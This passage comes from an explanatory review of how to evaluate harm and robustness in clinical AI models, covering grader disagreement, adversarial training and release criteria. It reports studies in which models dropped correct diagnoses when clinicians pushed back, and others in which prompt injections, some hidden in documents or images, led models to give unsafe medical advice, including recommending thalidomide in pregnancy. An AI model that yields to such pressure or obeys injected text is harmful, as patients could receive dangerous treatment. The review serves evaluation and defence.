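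A model that ignored clinicians completely would do well when given wrong notes, but it would also ignore valid corrections. Lopez and colleagues therefore argued against both the models' correct diagnoses and their wrong ones. GPT-4o gave up 97% of its correct diagnoses when given a plausible argument for a wrong one, and corrected 100% of its wrong diagnoses when given a good argument. The reasoning version of Qwen3 gave up only 6.6% of its correct diagnoses but corrected only 11.9% of its wrong ones. Evaluators need both figures because each model looks excellent on one of them.

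### False facts and injected instructions

False information can also enter through the case description or documents the model reads. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, put invented details into clinical cases. The answers elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt that discouraged this lowered the average from 66% to 44%. These rates count every elaboration equally, so they don't measure how many answers would have harmed a patient.

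Whether a model accepts a false claim also depends on the claim's apparent source. A later study led by Omar tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted errors more often in realistic discharge notes than in social media posts. Someone who can edit hospital notes is therefore a more serious threat than someone who spreads rumours online, and an honest mistake in the notes could do as much damage as a deliberate change.

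False reference material can mislead models even more effectively. Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, gave models subtly wrong medical passages, each supporting a particular wrong answer to an exam question. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3%. When the false material was a chain of reasoning, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 59.1%. This is a concern for clinical tools that look up articles before answering. These tools did best on NOHARM, but that test did not include planted articles.

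In a prompt injection, the attacker supplies text that the model should treat as data but instead treats as instructions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls the attack direct when the text is in the user's own prompt. In an indirect attack, the text reaches the model through another source, such as a web page or document. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* points out that attackers can also hide instructions in images.

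Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested prompt injections in simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. Five clinicians had sorted the 12 scenarios by how much harm the unsafe advice could do. The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 without one (3.7%). In 69.4% of the conversations with an injection, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later.

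The attacks worked almost as well in the most dangerous scenarios (91.7%) as in the least dangerous (100%). The exact figures by harm level are doubtful because the number of conversations at the two highest levels doesn't match the published list of scenarios.

Lee and colleagues also used prompt injection to try to make three larger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. They succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts, and none of the models recommended it without the injection. The test used one scenario with five attempts per model, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of about half. Companies have since replaced all three models.

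For the larger models, the simulated attacker controlled code in the patient's browser. An attacker with that access could rewrite the answer on the screen, however robust the model was. The result is more worrying for indirect attacks, where an outsider controls only a document that the model reads. To measure that risk, an evaluator should put the injected text in such a document.

### Can a language model grade harm?

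Testing 24 systems on all 1,100 NOHARM tasks produces at least 26,400 answers, far more than doctors could read, so researchers use language models to grade them. The results can depend on which grader they choose.

In IatroBench, Claude Opus 4.6 found some omission harm in 551 of the answers that it and Gemini 3 Flash both scored. Gemini gave 477 of these (86.6%) a score of zero. This gap may come from Gemini's scoring rules rather than an inability to recognize omissions. Two doctors, one of them Gringras, applied the same rules to 100 answers and agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Under these rules, an answer can't score above 1 if it offers at least one workable next step. Telling the patient to go to an emergency department is often enough, even if the answer leaves out what she asked for. Opus had instead checked each answer against a list of needed actions.

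Gringras concludes that the rules hide omissions and that a better grader would have the same problem. But Opus may instead have been too harsh. On the seven answers that Opus and both doctors scored, Opus gave an average of 1.43, while the doctors gave averages of 0.14 and 0.00. Seven answers are too few to settle the matter, and Gringras did not carry out the larger comparison he had planned.

Graders can also give different scores when they follow the same rules. In IatroBench, Google's models gave the lowest omission scores as graders and Anthropic's gave the highest, with OpenAI's in between. An evaluator who uses one company's model as the grader may partly be measuring that company's idea of a good answer.

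NOHARM's grader has an easier job because doctors have already rated how harmful each error would be, so it only has to identify which of the listed actions a plan contains. On 1,410 such decisions, its average agreement with three doctors was 0.80 on the kappa scale, compared with 0.78 between the doctors. The result was almost the same when a model from another company made the final check.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used language models to judge severity as well, which is a harder task. Five models each scored 2,849 answers to medical questions on seven kinds of harm, using a scale from 0 to 1. The final score for each kind of harm was the median of the five models' scores, and an answer counted as critical if any final score reached 0.4. On two sets of exam questions, 13.4% and 9.0% of answers were critical, compared with 2.9% on a set of research questions.

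The five graders, one of which had also written all the answers, scored harm very differently. Gemma 3 scored social harm at about twice the group's average, while Qwen2.5-Coder scored factual harm at less than half the average. Taking the median stops one extreme grader from deciding the result, but it can discard the only correct score. If one model detects a lethal drug interaction and scores it 0.9 while the other four give 0.1, the median is 0.1 and the answer passes.

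The seven kinds of harm do not include physical injury, so a fatal factual error and a trivial one both count as "informational" harm. The researchers calculate an overall score using weights they chose, with 0.25 for informational harm. As with average risk on the glucose grid, several slight harms can outweigh one severe harm. A ranking by overall score might therefore miss a severe harm that the rule for critical answers would catch.

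An automated grader that works well on poor answers may be less reliable on better ones. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* compared an automated grader's scores for false statements with a clinician's. The correlation was 0.90 for a basic model and 0.73 for one with extra medical training, which made fewer false statements. Some of the drop may be statistical, since scores that vary less tend to correlate less. Still, a grader checked on last year's models may not work as well on this year's, so doctors should recheck a sample of its decisions for each new model. The sample should include answers the grader scored as harmless, because any omissions it missed would be among them.

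## Choosing a defence and counting its cost to patients

Many defences change a model's predictions for every patient, including those whose data nobody has altered. If a defended model misses more cancers on untouched scans, the defence harms patients even when nobody attacks the model. An evaluator therefore has to count misses and false alarms with and without the defence, on both untouched and attacked data.

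### Training on attacked examples

Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal weights, θ, to make the average loss on the training data as small as possible. Adversarial training minimizes the loss that remains after an attack:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ max L(θ; x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For each batch of training patients, the developer:

1. runs an attack, usually PGD, to find the change δ that most increases the loss;
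2. adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered data, keeping the correct diagnosis as the label;
3. attacks the adjusted model again, because the old changes may no longer fool it.

The loss treats all errors alike unless the developer weights it by harm, as in the cost-sensitive certified training described earlier.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that helps explain why this training can lower accuracy. They altered images so that a network mistook each for a randomly chosen wrong class, then relabelled them with those classes. A radiologist would have seen ordinary images with the wrong labels. Yet a new network trained only on these images reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares correct in each class) of 59.2% on untouched slides of colon tissue, where guessing would give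 11%. The faint patterns that attackers exploit therefore also help with diagnosis, so a network that learns to ignore them loses useful information.

### The price on untouched images

*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) reports the most encouraging result. On untouched X-rays, a network trained on 191,027 chest X-rays with separate batch normalisation did not differ significantly from an ordinary network in AUC, sensitivity or specificity. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network according to their average and spread in each batch of images. Attacked images produce different signals from untouched ones, so Han and colleagues gave each kind its own normalisation layers and shared all the other weights.

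That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test had only 202 scans and a significance threshold of p < 0.001, so it could easily have missed a loss of a few percentage points. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the defended network was slightly worse at detecting some conditions, including an enlarged heart. With much smaller sets of knee and lung scans, adversarial training without the separate layers clearly lowered AUC.

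The network gets its accuracy from one set of normalisation layers and its robustness from the other, which is also a practical problem because a hospital doesn't know which images someone has altered. Using the layers for untouched images throughout probably gives up much of the robustness, while using the other set probably brings back the loss of accuracy.

Other researchers found a clearer loss. Balanced accuracy fell by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five image datasets that Mouton and colleagues tested. In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, a skin-lesion model lost 12% of its accuracy. The researchers report that adding filters such as JPEG compression cut the loss to 3% and blocked 72% of attacked images. But they also write that this model kept 89% of its original accuracy, which would be a loss of 11%.

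*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) defended a vision-language model that answers written questions about images, using about 89,000 questions on eight kinds of medical image. Overall accuracy on untouched images fell by less than three percentage points. On cross-sectional scans of the retina, though, it fell from 99.3% to 94.5%, making errors about eight times as common, while on photographs of the retina it rose slightly. The only attack used was PGD on the image, so the result may not hold against other attacks or altered questions.

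Better training methods may reduce this loss. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that changing a vision-language model's deeper layers tends to damage its ordinary accuracy. Its method improved on a standard form of adversarial training by 10.8% on untouched images and 4.4% on attacked ones, averaged over 16 general benchmarks. The gains may not be the same on medical scans.

### The price on patient records

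Djilani and colleagues defended their tabular foundation models without changing any weights. Each model uses a set of example records to make its predictions, and they replaced some of these records with attacked versions. They concluded that this had little effect on performance on untouched data. For TabICL on the intensive-care records, sensitivity hardly changed, but precision fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. Together with the other published figures, this implies that specificity fell from about 84% to 82%, or 21 more false alarms per 1,000 patients.

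Ordinary adversarial training lowered the sensitivity of STG, the most robust of the five models compared earlier, from 77.6% to 62.6% on untouched records and from 63.6% to 45.1% under attack. TabNet's sensitivity rose from 79.7% to 98.4% on untouched records and from 5.5% to 58.5% under attack, but this may not be an improvement, because a model can raise its sensitivity by flagging more people. *TabularBench* (2024) lists several defended versions of TabNet that scored 100% on the same records with and without an attack, as a model that flagged every patient would. Djilani and colleagues confirmed that TabNet flagged everyone in a set of credit records.

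| Work | Untouched data | Under attack | Sensitivity and specificity given separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, chest X-rays | No significant change | Limited loss | Yes, on untouched data |
| Mouton and colleagues, colon tissue | 88.6% → 76.1% | Almost 0% → at least 57% | No, balanced accuracy |
| Pramana and colleagues, eight image types | 95.4% → 92.8% | 26.1% → 82.3% | No, accuracy |
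| Djilani and colleagues, TabICL | 75.5% → 76.2% | 30.5% → 54.7% | Sensitivity only |
| *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, skin lesions | 12% lower | 58% fewer successful attacks | No, accuracy |

Most of these results can't be turned into a harm score, because they don't show which kind of error rose.

A defended model also needs to be tested against more than one kind of attack. Eniolade's adversarially trained XGBoost model had a perfect score against the gradient attack. The same audit moved patients' records step by step towards the nearest record with the opposite outcome. The model's prediction changed after 44 steps on average, compared with 42 for a random forest without adversarial training. The test is crude, but it gives little sign of the protection the perfect score implied.

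### Checks, votes and referrals

Other defences don't change the model's weights. An anomaly detector flags unusual inputs, and a filter tries to remove the attack by blurring or compressing the image. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) points out that such methods offer no guarantee of protection when they fail to detect or remove a change. The ROAST detectors, for example, missed almost three in ten false readings. Filters can also erase signs of disease, such as the tiny specks of calcium that sometimes indicate breast cancer, so an evaluator should also filter images that haven't been tampered with and check the model's sensitivity on them.

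An ensemble combines several predictions, usually by majority vote. Gabriel and Yusuf tried a vote over five copies of each chest X-ray, each randomly flipped or shifted by a few pixels. Flipping puts the heart on the wrong side of the chest, so voting over flipped copies could cause new errors.

Voting among different models works only if the same attack doesn't fool most of them. On the intensive-care records, the attack designed for TabNet cut TabNet's sensitivity to 5.5% but left STG at 77.0% and another neural network, RLN, at 76.0%. Djilani and colleagues did not test a vote, but by their figures a majority vote among the three would still have flagged at least 53% of the positive cases. An attacker who knew about the vote would try to fool two models at once.

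A model can also abstain and pass uncertain cases to a clinician. Suppose a miss still counts as much as 9 false alarms, and the delay and staff time for a review count as much as 0.3 false alarms. If the clinician always decides correctly, a review is worthwhile when the expected harm of doing nothing (9p at a predicted risk of p) and the expected harm of acting (1 − p) both exceed 0.3. This is true for risks between 3.3% and 70%.

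This makes some attacks harder. In the earlier logistic example, changing the patient's three inputs by 0.123 standard deviations was enough to bring her risk to the 10% threshold. To avoid a review, the attacker would have to push her risk below 3.3%, which takes a change of about 0.85 standard deviations, or about seven times as much. Many neural networks are so fragile that even this wider margin might not stop an attacker.

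Reviews also add to the total harm. If 200 of every 1,000 patients fall in the uncertain range, reviewing them adds 60 units, so the reviews must prevent at least seven misses or 60 false alarms to offset this. An attacker could also overwhelm the reviewers by making ordinary cases look uncertain. Review helps only if the clinician can still read the case correctly after the tampering, which is probably possible with a faintly altered X-ray but not with a falsified creatinine result.

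### Securing the data path

A hospital can instead make inputs harder to alter. A scanner can sign each image with a secret key at capture, and the model's software can refuse any image whose signature no longer matches. Without the key, an intruder can't replace the signature as they could a hash stored beside the image. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* also recommends access controls and limits on how many queries a user can send, which would slow attacks that learn from a model's outputs.

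Signatures leave sensitivity and specificity unchanged for images that pass the check. But genuine images can fail it, for instance because other software has compressed them, and the patient then waits while staff retrieve the original. If 1% fail, this delays ten patients in every 1,000.

A signature can't detect a pattern stuck to the camera lens, a faulty sensor or a patient who lies. Signing each new patient's data also leaves the training data exposed unless the hospital protects those records and their labels, and it can't repair a model already trained on tampered data. In *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026) tampered with the training data of models that diagnose Parkinson's disease, using records from 1,084 people. The accuracy of a random forest fell by 20%, and both false positives and false negatives rose.

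### When a defence pays

Model A, from the earlier examples, causes 270 units of harm per 1,000 patients on untouched data and 620 when an attacker can alter every record. Suppose a defended version causes 300 and 420. If q is the share of use under attack, the expected harm is

undefended: 270(1 − q) + 620q

defended: 300(1 − q) + 420q.

The defence adds 30 units of harm when there is no attack and prevents 200 when there is one. If q is the probability of an attack, expected harm is the same with or without the defence when 30(1 − q) = 200q, which gives q = 30/230, or about 13%.

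| Share of use under attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 270 | 300 |
| 1% | 274 | 301 |
| 13% | 316 | 316 |
| 50% | 445 | 360 |

This defence reduces total harm only if attacks affect more than about one patient in eight, which seems very unlikely given that nobody has documented such an attack on a deployed clinical model. If attacks affected one patient in 1,000, a defence that prevented the same 200 units of harm would be worthwhile only if it added no more than 0.2 units per 1,000 untouched patients, or one extra false alarm per 5,000. Most adversarial training adds far more harm than this, but a well-run signature check might not.

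The same calculation applies to TabICL on the intensive-care records. With a miss weighted at nine false alarms, the defence adds about 16 units of harm per 1,000 patients when no records are altered. It prevents about 174 units if an attacker alters the records of all the positive cases, so the break-even share is about 8%. The true figure could be higher or lower, because Djilani and colleagues did not attack the negative cases to measure how many false alarms an attacker could cause.

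People sometimes justify a defence by pointing to a single catastrophe, such as an attack that kills a patient. Suppose such a death counts as much as 10,000 false alarms and there are no other attacks. A defence that adds harm equal to 30 false alarms per 1,000 patients is then worthwhile if it prevents one death in every 333,000 patients, so even a very rare attack seems to justify it.

But deaths from ordinary errors must count just as much. Suppose the 30 units consist of two more misses and 12 more false alarms. If one miss in 100 is fatal, the defence causes one extra death per 50,000 patients, or almost seven for each death it prevents. The original weight of 9 for a miss was too low to include those deaths. The argument from catastrophe is stronger when ordinary errors almost never cause the same outcome, as with a thousandfold overdose. A hard limit on the dose can prevent such a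 death without changing the model's other predictions. GlucOS similarly limits how much insulin an untrusted model can give.

### Ordinary errors without an attacker

Some researchers think the effort would do more good elsewhere. Finlayson worried more about models that fail in new groups of patients. The example supports him, since attacks on 1% of uses would add only 3.5 units to the 270 that model A already causes. Simple corrections can also prevent more harm than such attacks would add. Lowering ADNEX's cutoff to 6% saved about 30 units per 1,000 women.

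Defenders of robustness tests usually reply that the tests reveal weaknesses that matter even if nobody attacks. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes one such test for models that recommend sepsis treatment. The researchers add random noise to a patient's creatinine, keep blood pressure and similar measurements the same, and measure how much the recommended doses change. A large change suggests that the model has copied a treatment habit from old records. But a model that gave everyone the same dose would score perfectly, and a good model should respond to a real rise in creatinine.

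Mouton and colleagues provide better evidence for the reply. They tested their networks on images with blur, noise, compression and changed contrast, and adversarial training helped on four of the five datasets.

| Balanced accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue, untouched | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Colon tissue, degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, untouched | 82.9% | 72.6% |
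| Retinal scans, degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The training raises average performance only if more than 37% of the colon images or 24% of the retinal scans are degraded, according to the break-even calculation. Few clinics would accept that many poor images, or a model that gets most of them wrong. The researchers also note that training ordinary networks on degraded images might narrow the gap.

The reply has less support when the change is a new hospital, where Han and colleagues found their defended network about as good as the ordinary one or slightly worse. Six radiologists also rated maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. On X-rays, the average score was 2.69 out of 5 for the defended network and 0.57 for the ordinary one. Such maps might help a doctor notice when a model relies on the wrong part of an image, but the study did not test whether they improved diagnosis. A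 hospital worried about a new scanner will learn more by testing the model on images from that scanner.

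## Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release

After running these tests, an evaluator still has to decide whether doctors should use the model. The results are usually mixed. For example, a model may do less harm than doctors working alone but miss too many cases in older patients. People who already want to release it will find reasons to overlook the bad result.

### Limits set before the test

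An acceptance limit is a result that a model must reach before release. The evaluator should write down the limits before seeing any results. The table applies five invented limits to model A from the earlier examples, which was tested on 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick. A miss counts as 9 units of harm and a false alarm as 1. Suppose doctors working without a model miss 25 of the sick patients and raise 100 false alarms, for a total harm of 325.

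| Measure | Limit | Model A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm, untouched data | Below current care (325) | 270 | Pass |
| Total harm, every record attacked | Below treating everyone or no one (900) | 620 | Pass |
| Misses that clinicians rate as severe | None | None | Pass |
| Sick patients missed, under 70 | At most 15% | 4 of 70 (6%) | Pass |
| Sick patients missed, 70 and over | At most 15% | 6 of 30 (20%) | Fail |

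Current care is a harder baseline to beat than treating everyone or no one. A model that caused 600 units of harm on untouched data would beat both, but it would cause almost twice as much harm as the doctors. The evaluator should compare the model and the doctors on the same patients. If doctors will see the model's advice and make the final decision, the evaluator should measure the harm from their decisions, not from the model's output alone.

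Model A misses only 10% of sick patients overall, so it would have passed without separate limits for each age group. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers collect evidence on whether a device benefits people of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages similarly.

Although the model failed in older patients, keeping it away from them would leave them worse off if doctors on their own miss 9 of those 30 patients. Basing the limit on current care's miss rate in the same group would avoid this. Thirty patients are also too few to judge by, since the 95% confidence interval for the model's 20% miss rate runs from about 10% to 37%. With 300 sick older patients and the same miss rate, the interval would run from about 16% to 25%, and the evaluator could be fairly sure that the model had failed. The plan therefore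 needs a minimum number of patients in each group as well as a limit.

### How little a clean record proves

Model A made no severe misses in the test, but it could still make them in use. If a model makes severe errors at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n randomly drawn cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

If a model makes no severe errors in 300 test cases, its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Model A made none in 1,000 cases, so its true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 300 severe errors in every 100,000 patients.

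To show that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, an evaluator needs about 30,000 cases without one. If one occurs, the number rises to about 47,000.

Only patients who could suffer the error count towards n. In a screening programme where 1% of people have cancer, 300 randomly chosen people include about three with cancer. If the model finds all three, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%.

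A clean test result is even weaker evidence of safety when the developer has tested several versions of a model. A model that makes severe errors in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of making none in 300 cases. If a developer tests ten equally bad versions, each on new cases, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The evaluator should therefore ask how many versions the developer tried, and test the chosen one again on patients whose data nobody has used before.

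If 300 randomly chosen patients' records all withstand one fixed attack, the 3/n rule limits how often that attack would succeed on similar patients. It gives no limit for other attacks, because attackers don't choose their changes at random. On one dataset, for example, TabICL withstood a gradient attack well but not the gradient-free search that Djilani and colleagues added. A certificate covers every change within its radius, but the evaluator can still check only a sample of patients.

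### A single score for security

A hospital without security staff might prefer one number. Eniolade proposed the Security Posture Score in a 2026 preprint. It runs from 0 to 100 and combines four components, each scored from 0 to 1:

- **Gradient attack (35%):** 1 minus the fall in AUC under a single-step attack.
- **Membership inference (25%):** how well the model hides whether a particular person's record was in its training data. A model scores 1 if an attacker can only guess.
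- **Calibration (20%):** 1 minus 12 times the average gap between predicted and observed risk. A gap of 8.3 percentage points or more scores 0.
- **Boundary attack (20%):** the average number of small steps towards a patient with the opposite outcome before the prediction changes, divided by the maximum of 100.

A model with a total score of 80 or more is rated "production", one with at least 65 but less than 80 is "conditional", and one with a lower score is "not recommended". Here are five of the six models Eniolade scored.

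| Model | Gradient attack | Membership | Calibration | Boundary attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, logistic | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.8 |
| Breast tumours, XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.4 |
| Intensive care, logistic | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.6 |
| Intensive care, random forest | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 59.6 |
| Intensive care, XGBoost | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.7 |

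The two logistic models have almost the same total but need different fixes. The tumour model fails under a gradient attack. The intensive-care model's predicted risks are wrong by 33.5 percentage points on average, which would mislead doctors every day, even without an attacker.

High scores on some components can also make up for a low score on another. A model with that calibration and full marks elsewhere would score exactly 80 and get the verdict "production". A model whose AUC fell under attack from 0.99 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing, would get the same score and verdict if it had full marks elsewhere.

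The weights came from discussions with clinical informatics staff, compliance specialists and security researchers, and nobody has independently validated them. Changing them can change which model ranks higher. In intensive care, the random forest scores four points higher than the logistic model, but moving ten percentage points of weight to the gradient attack (five from calibration and five from the boundary attack) would put the logistic model ahead, 62 to 57.

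The boundary scores for breast tumours are probably an artefact of the measurement units. A hundred steps of 0.05 cover a distance of only 5, far less than the differences in cell-nucleus area between patients. Most walks would end long before reaching a patient with the opposite outcome, so even a fragile model would get nearly the full 20 points.

The most serious problem is that no component measures whether the model is useful. A model that gives every patient the average risk would score close to 100, although using it would be the same as treating no one (or everyone). Its AUC is 0.5 with or without an attack, its output reveals nothing about who was in the training data, its predictions match the overall death rate, and no step changes its answer. Membership inference measures a harm to privacy, so it should have its own limit instead of making up a quarter of a score that people may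 read as a measure of patient safety. An evaluator can still use the four components if each has its own minimum and the model must first beat current care.

### AI agents as auditors

The AI agents that ran Eniolade's attacks also had to calculate this score. Each agent received instructions that outlined the attacks and had at most 40 turns to write the programs, run them and save a report. Three models each tried six tasks three times, for a total of 54 runs.

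Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs, but GPT-4o completed only 11. Five of GPT-4o's seven failures ended with no report and one with an empty file, which a hospital would notice. The seventh looked like a finished audit. Its four components were close enough to the correct values, but GPT-4o added them up wrongly and reported a total of 34.84 instead of 56.84. A hospital could catch that mistake by recalculating the total from the components.

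Eighteen successes out of 18 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%, even if the runs were independent. Three attempts at the same task are probably less informative than three different tasks.

The grading was also lenient, accepting a total within 5 points of the reference and components within 0.10. The intensive-care XGBoost model's correct total is 77.7, so an agent could have reported 82, changed the verdict from "conditional" to "production" and still received full marks. But every successful run on that task reported a total between 77.4 and 77.8. Eniolade suggests a harder test in which the agent gets only the security aims and has to choose the attacks itself. That would be closer to an auditor's job, since much of the skill is in finding attacks the developer did not expect.

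### What regulators require in late 2026

No general rule in the United States or the European Union requires a harm-weighted score or sets a minimum robust accuracy for clinical models. Developers mostly work from two FDA guidance documents, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, and ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Researchers who publish a model also use the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline.

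| Text | Status in December 2026 | Attacks on inputs | Harm of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, mostly recommendations | Recommends security tests, but does not list adversarial perturbations among them | Asks about patient harm, without weights |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Names altered inputs as a threat | Recommends a risk assessment, without weights |
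| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet in force for high-risk systems | Requires protection where appropriate | Requires accuracy figures, without weights |
| ISO 14971 | Voluntary standard | No particular test | Severity and probability of each harm |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting guideline | No item | Asks for the reasons behind thresholds |

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) describes what the law requires of manufacturers seeking permission to sell a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. They must submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses and a list of the software's components, and they must have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The guidance recommends much more, including penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, and fuzz tests, which feed the software malformed or unexpected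 data. It also recommends that test reports state how independent the testers were from the developers.

The guidance also recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter data on it. A manufacturer that took this seriously would test what happens when someone changes a scan or a glucose reading on its way to the model. But a manufacturer could also follow the recommendation by signing the data, without running a gradient attack. Neither fuzz testing nor random noise is a substitute for such an attack.

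The cybersecurity section of the FDA's draft AI guidance covers inputs that someone has altered to deceive a model. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The FDA had put it on a lower-priority list the year before.

Rules for particular kinds of device can be stricter. The binding rule for glucose sensors limits errors by their consequences and bans certain dangerous readings. The FDA is still adding such rules, including a set that covers false positives and algorithm failure in software that analyses images from a swallowed camera, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026).

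In the EU, Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must guard against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This is the clearest legal requirement to defend against adversarial examples, and developers would struggle to show compliance without testing some attacks. But the article does not prescribe a test, a perturbation budget or a pass mark. Its general duty of resilience also concerns unauthorised third parties, so it may not cover a doctor who alters images from his own clinic to commit fraud.

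These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 15. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency.
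- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate. In the original Act, these include medical devices that need an outside body's approval.

According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay is that companies should have technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Until those standards exist, a developer can't be sure how much robustness is "appropriate".

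TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item reporting checklist that an international group led by Gary Collins published in 2024. Researchers who follow it explain how they chose thresholds and performance measures, report performance with confidence intervals for key groups of patients, and describe any correction for class imbalance and any recalibration that followed. They also state how users should handle poor-quality or missing inputs. A reader could use this information to calculate a harm-weighted score if the paper also gives the counts of misses and false alarms. The checklist does not include tests against deliberate tampering, and a paper can satisfy every item while describing an unsafe model, because the checklist covers what researchers report, not how well the model performs.

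### Risk grids when the chance of attack is unknown

ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Many manufacturers plot each risk on a grid of severity against probability and mark in advance which squares are unacceptable. The grid is optional, but the standard requires limits for acceptable risk, including for harms whose probability nobody can estimate.

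According to the FDA's cybersecurity guidance, the likelihood of tampering can't be calculated from past data or modelling. The FDA instead recommends a separate security assessment based on exploitability, which is how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness. A low accident rate doesn't show that a device is safe from attack. In one of the FDA's examples, a doctor might occasionally trigger a software fault by chance, and the manufacturer might reasonably accept that risk, but an attacker who learns of the fault can trigger it continuously.

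Exploitability is easier to test than the probability of an attack, but the two can differ widely. The weakness that HiddenLayer found in a medical note-taking assistant was easy to discover, but nobody is known to have used it against patients. A manufacturer that replaced "frequent" with "easy" on its risk grid could spend heavily to prevent attacks that never happen, but rating an attack "rare" because nobody has documented one could leave patients unprotected when the first attack happens.

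The probability that tampering harms a patient is the chance that someone tampers with the record multiplied by the chance that the altered record then leads to harm. An attack test gives some evidence about the second. Suppose an altered record leads to a dangerous miss 40% of the time and 5% of those misses are fatal, so there is one death for every 50 altered records. If a hospital accepts at most one extra death per million patients, it can tolerate tampering with no more than one record in 20,000. It then has to judge only whether attacks could exceed that rate, which is easier than estimating how often they will happen. A stronger attack might do more harm than the one tested, so the true limit could be lower.

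An average rate can also hide an attack on many patients at once. In a hospital with 100,000 patients a year, a rate of one record in 20,000 is five records a year. If an intruder altered 5,000 records in one night, that would equal 1,000 years of alterations at that rate. The FDA recommends that manufacturers separately describe how a device would withstand an attack that could harm many patients.

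The FDA is considering a different grid for generative AI, which writes text or creates images, and in August it asked for comments on how to assess the risks of such devices (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) says the proposed grid combines how independently a device acts with how serious a wrong output would be. Independence affects whether a clinician can catch an error before it reaches the patient, so it covers part of the probability of harm, but it doesn't measure how easily someone could cause the error.

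### Testing again after a change

A release decision applies to one version of a model. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer get updates approved in advance by submitting a plan that describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what results they must achieve. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer then doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers.

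The plan should require repeating the whole evaluation after each update, since an update that fixes one error can cause another. A new version of model A might miss ten patients, as the old one did, but five of them could be patients the old version would have caught. The total harm would be the same, yet doctors who had learned where the old model often failed might now check the wrong cases.

Evaluators should also create new altered records to attack the new version, because those saved from the last test may no longer cause errors even if the model is no safer.

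A model sometimes needs retesting even if it hasn't changed. Model A, for example, became worse than treating no one when the disease was rarer. A new scanner or a stronger attack method can also mean that an earlier result no longer holds. The FDA recommends repeating security tests regularly, such as once a year, because weaknesses tend to become easier to exploit as a device ages. Before using a model, the hospital should decide which results would make it withdraw the model and who has the authority to withdraw it, because staff may later depend on the model.
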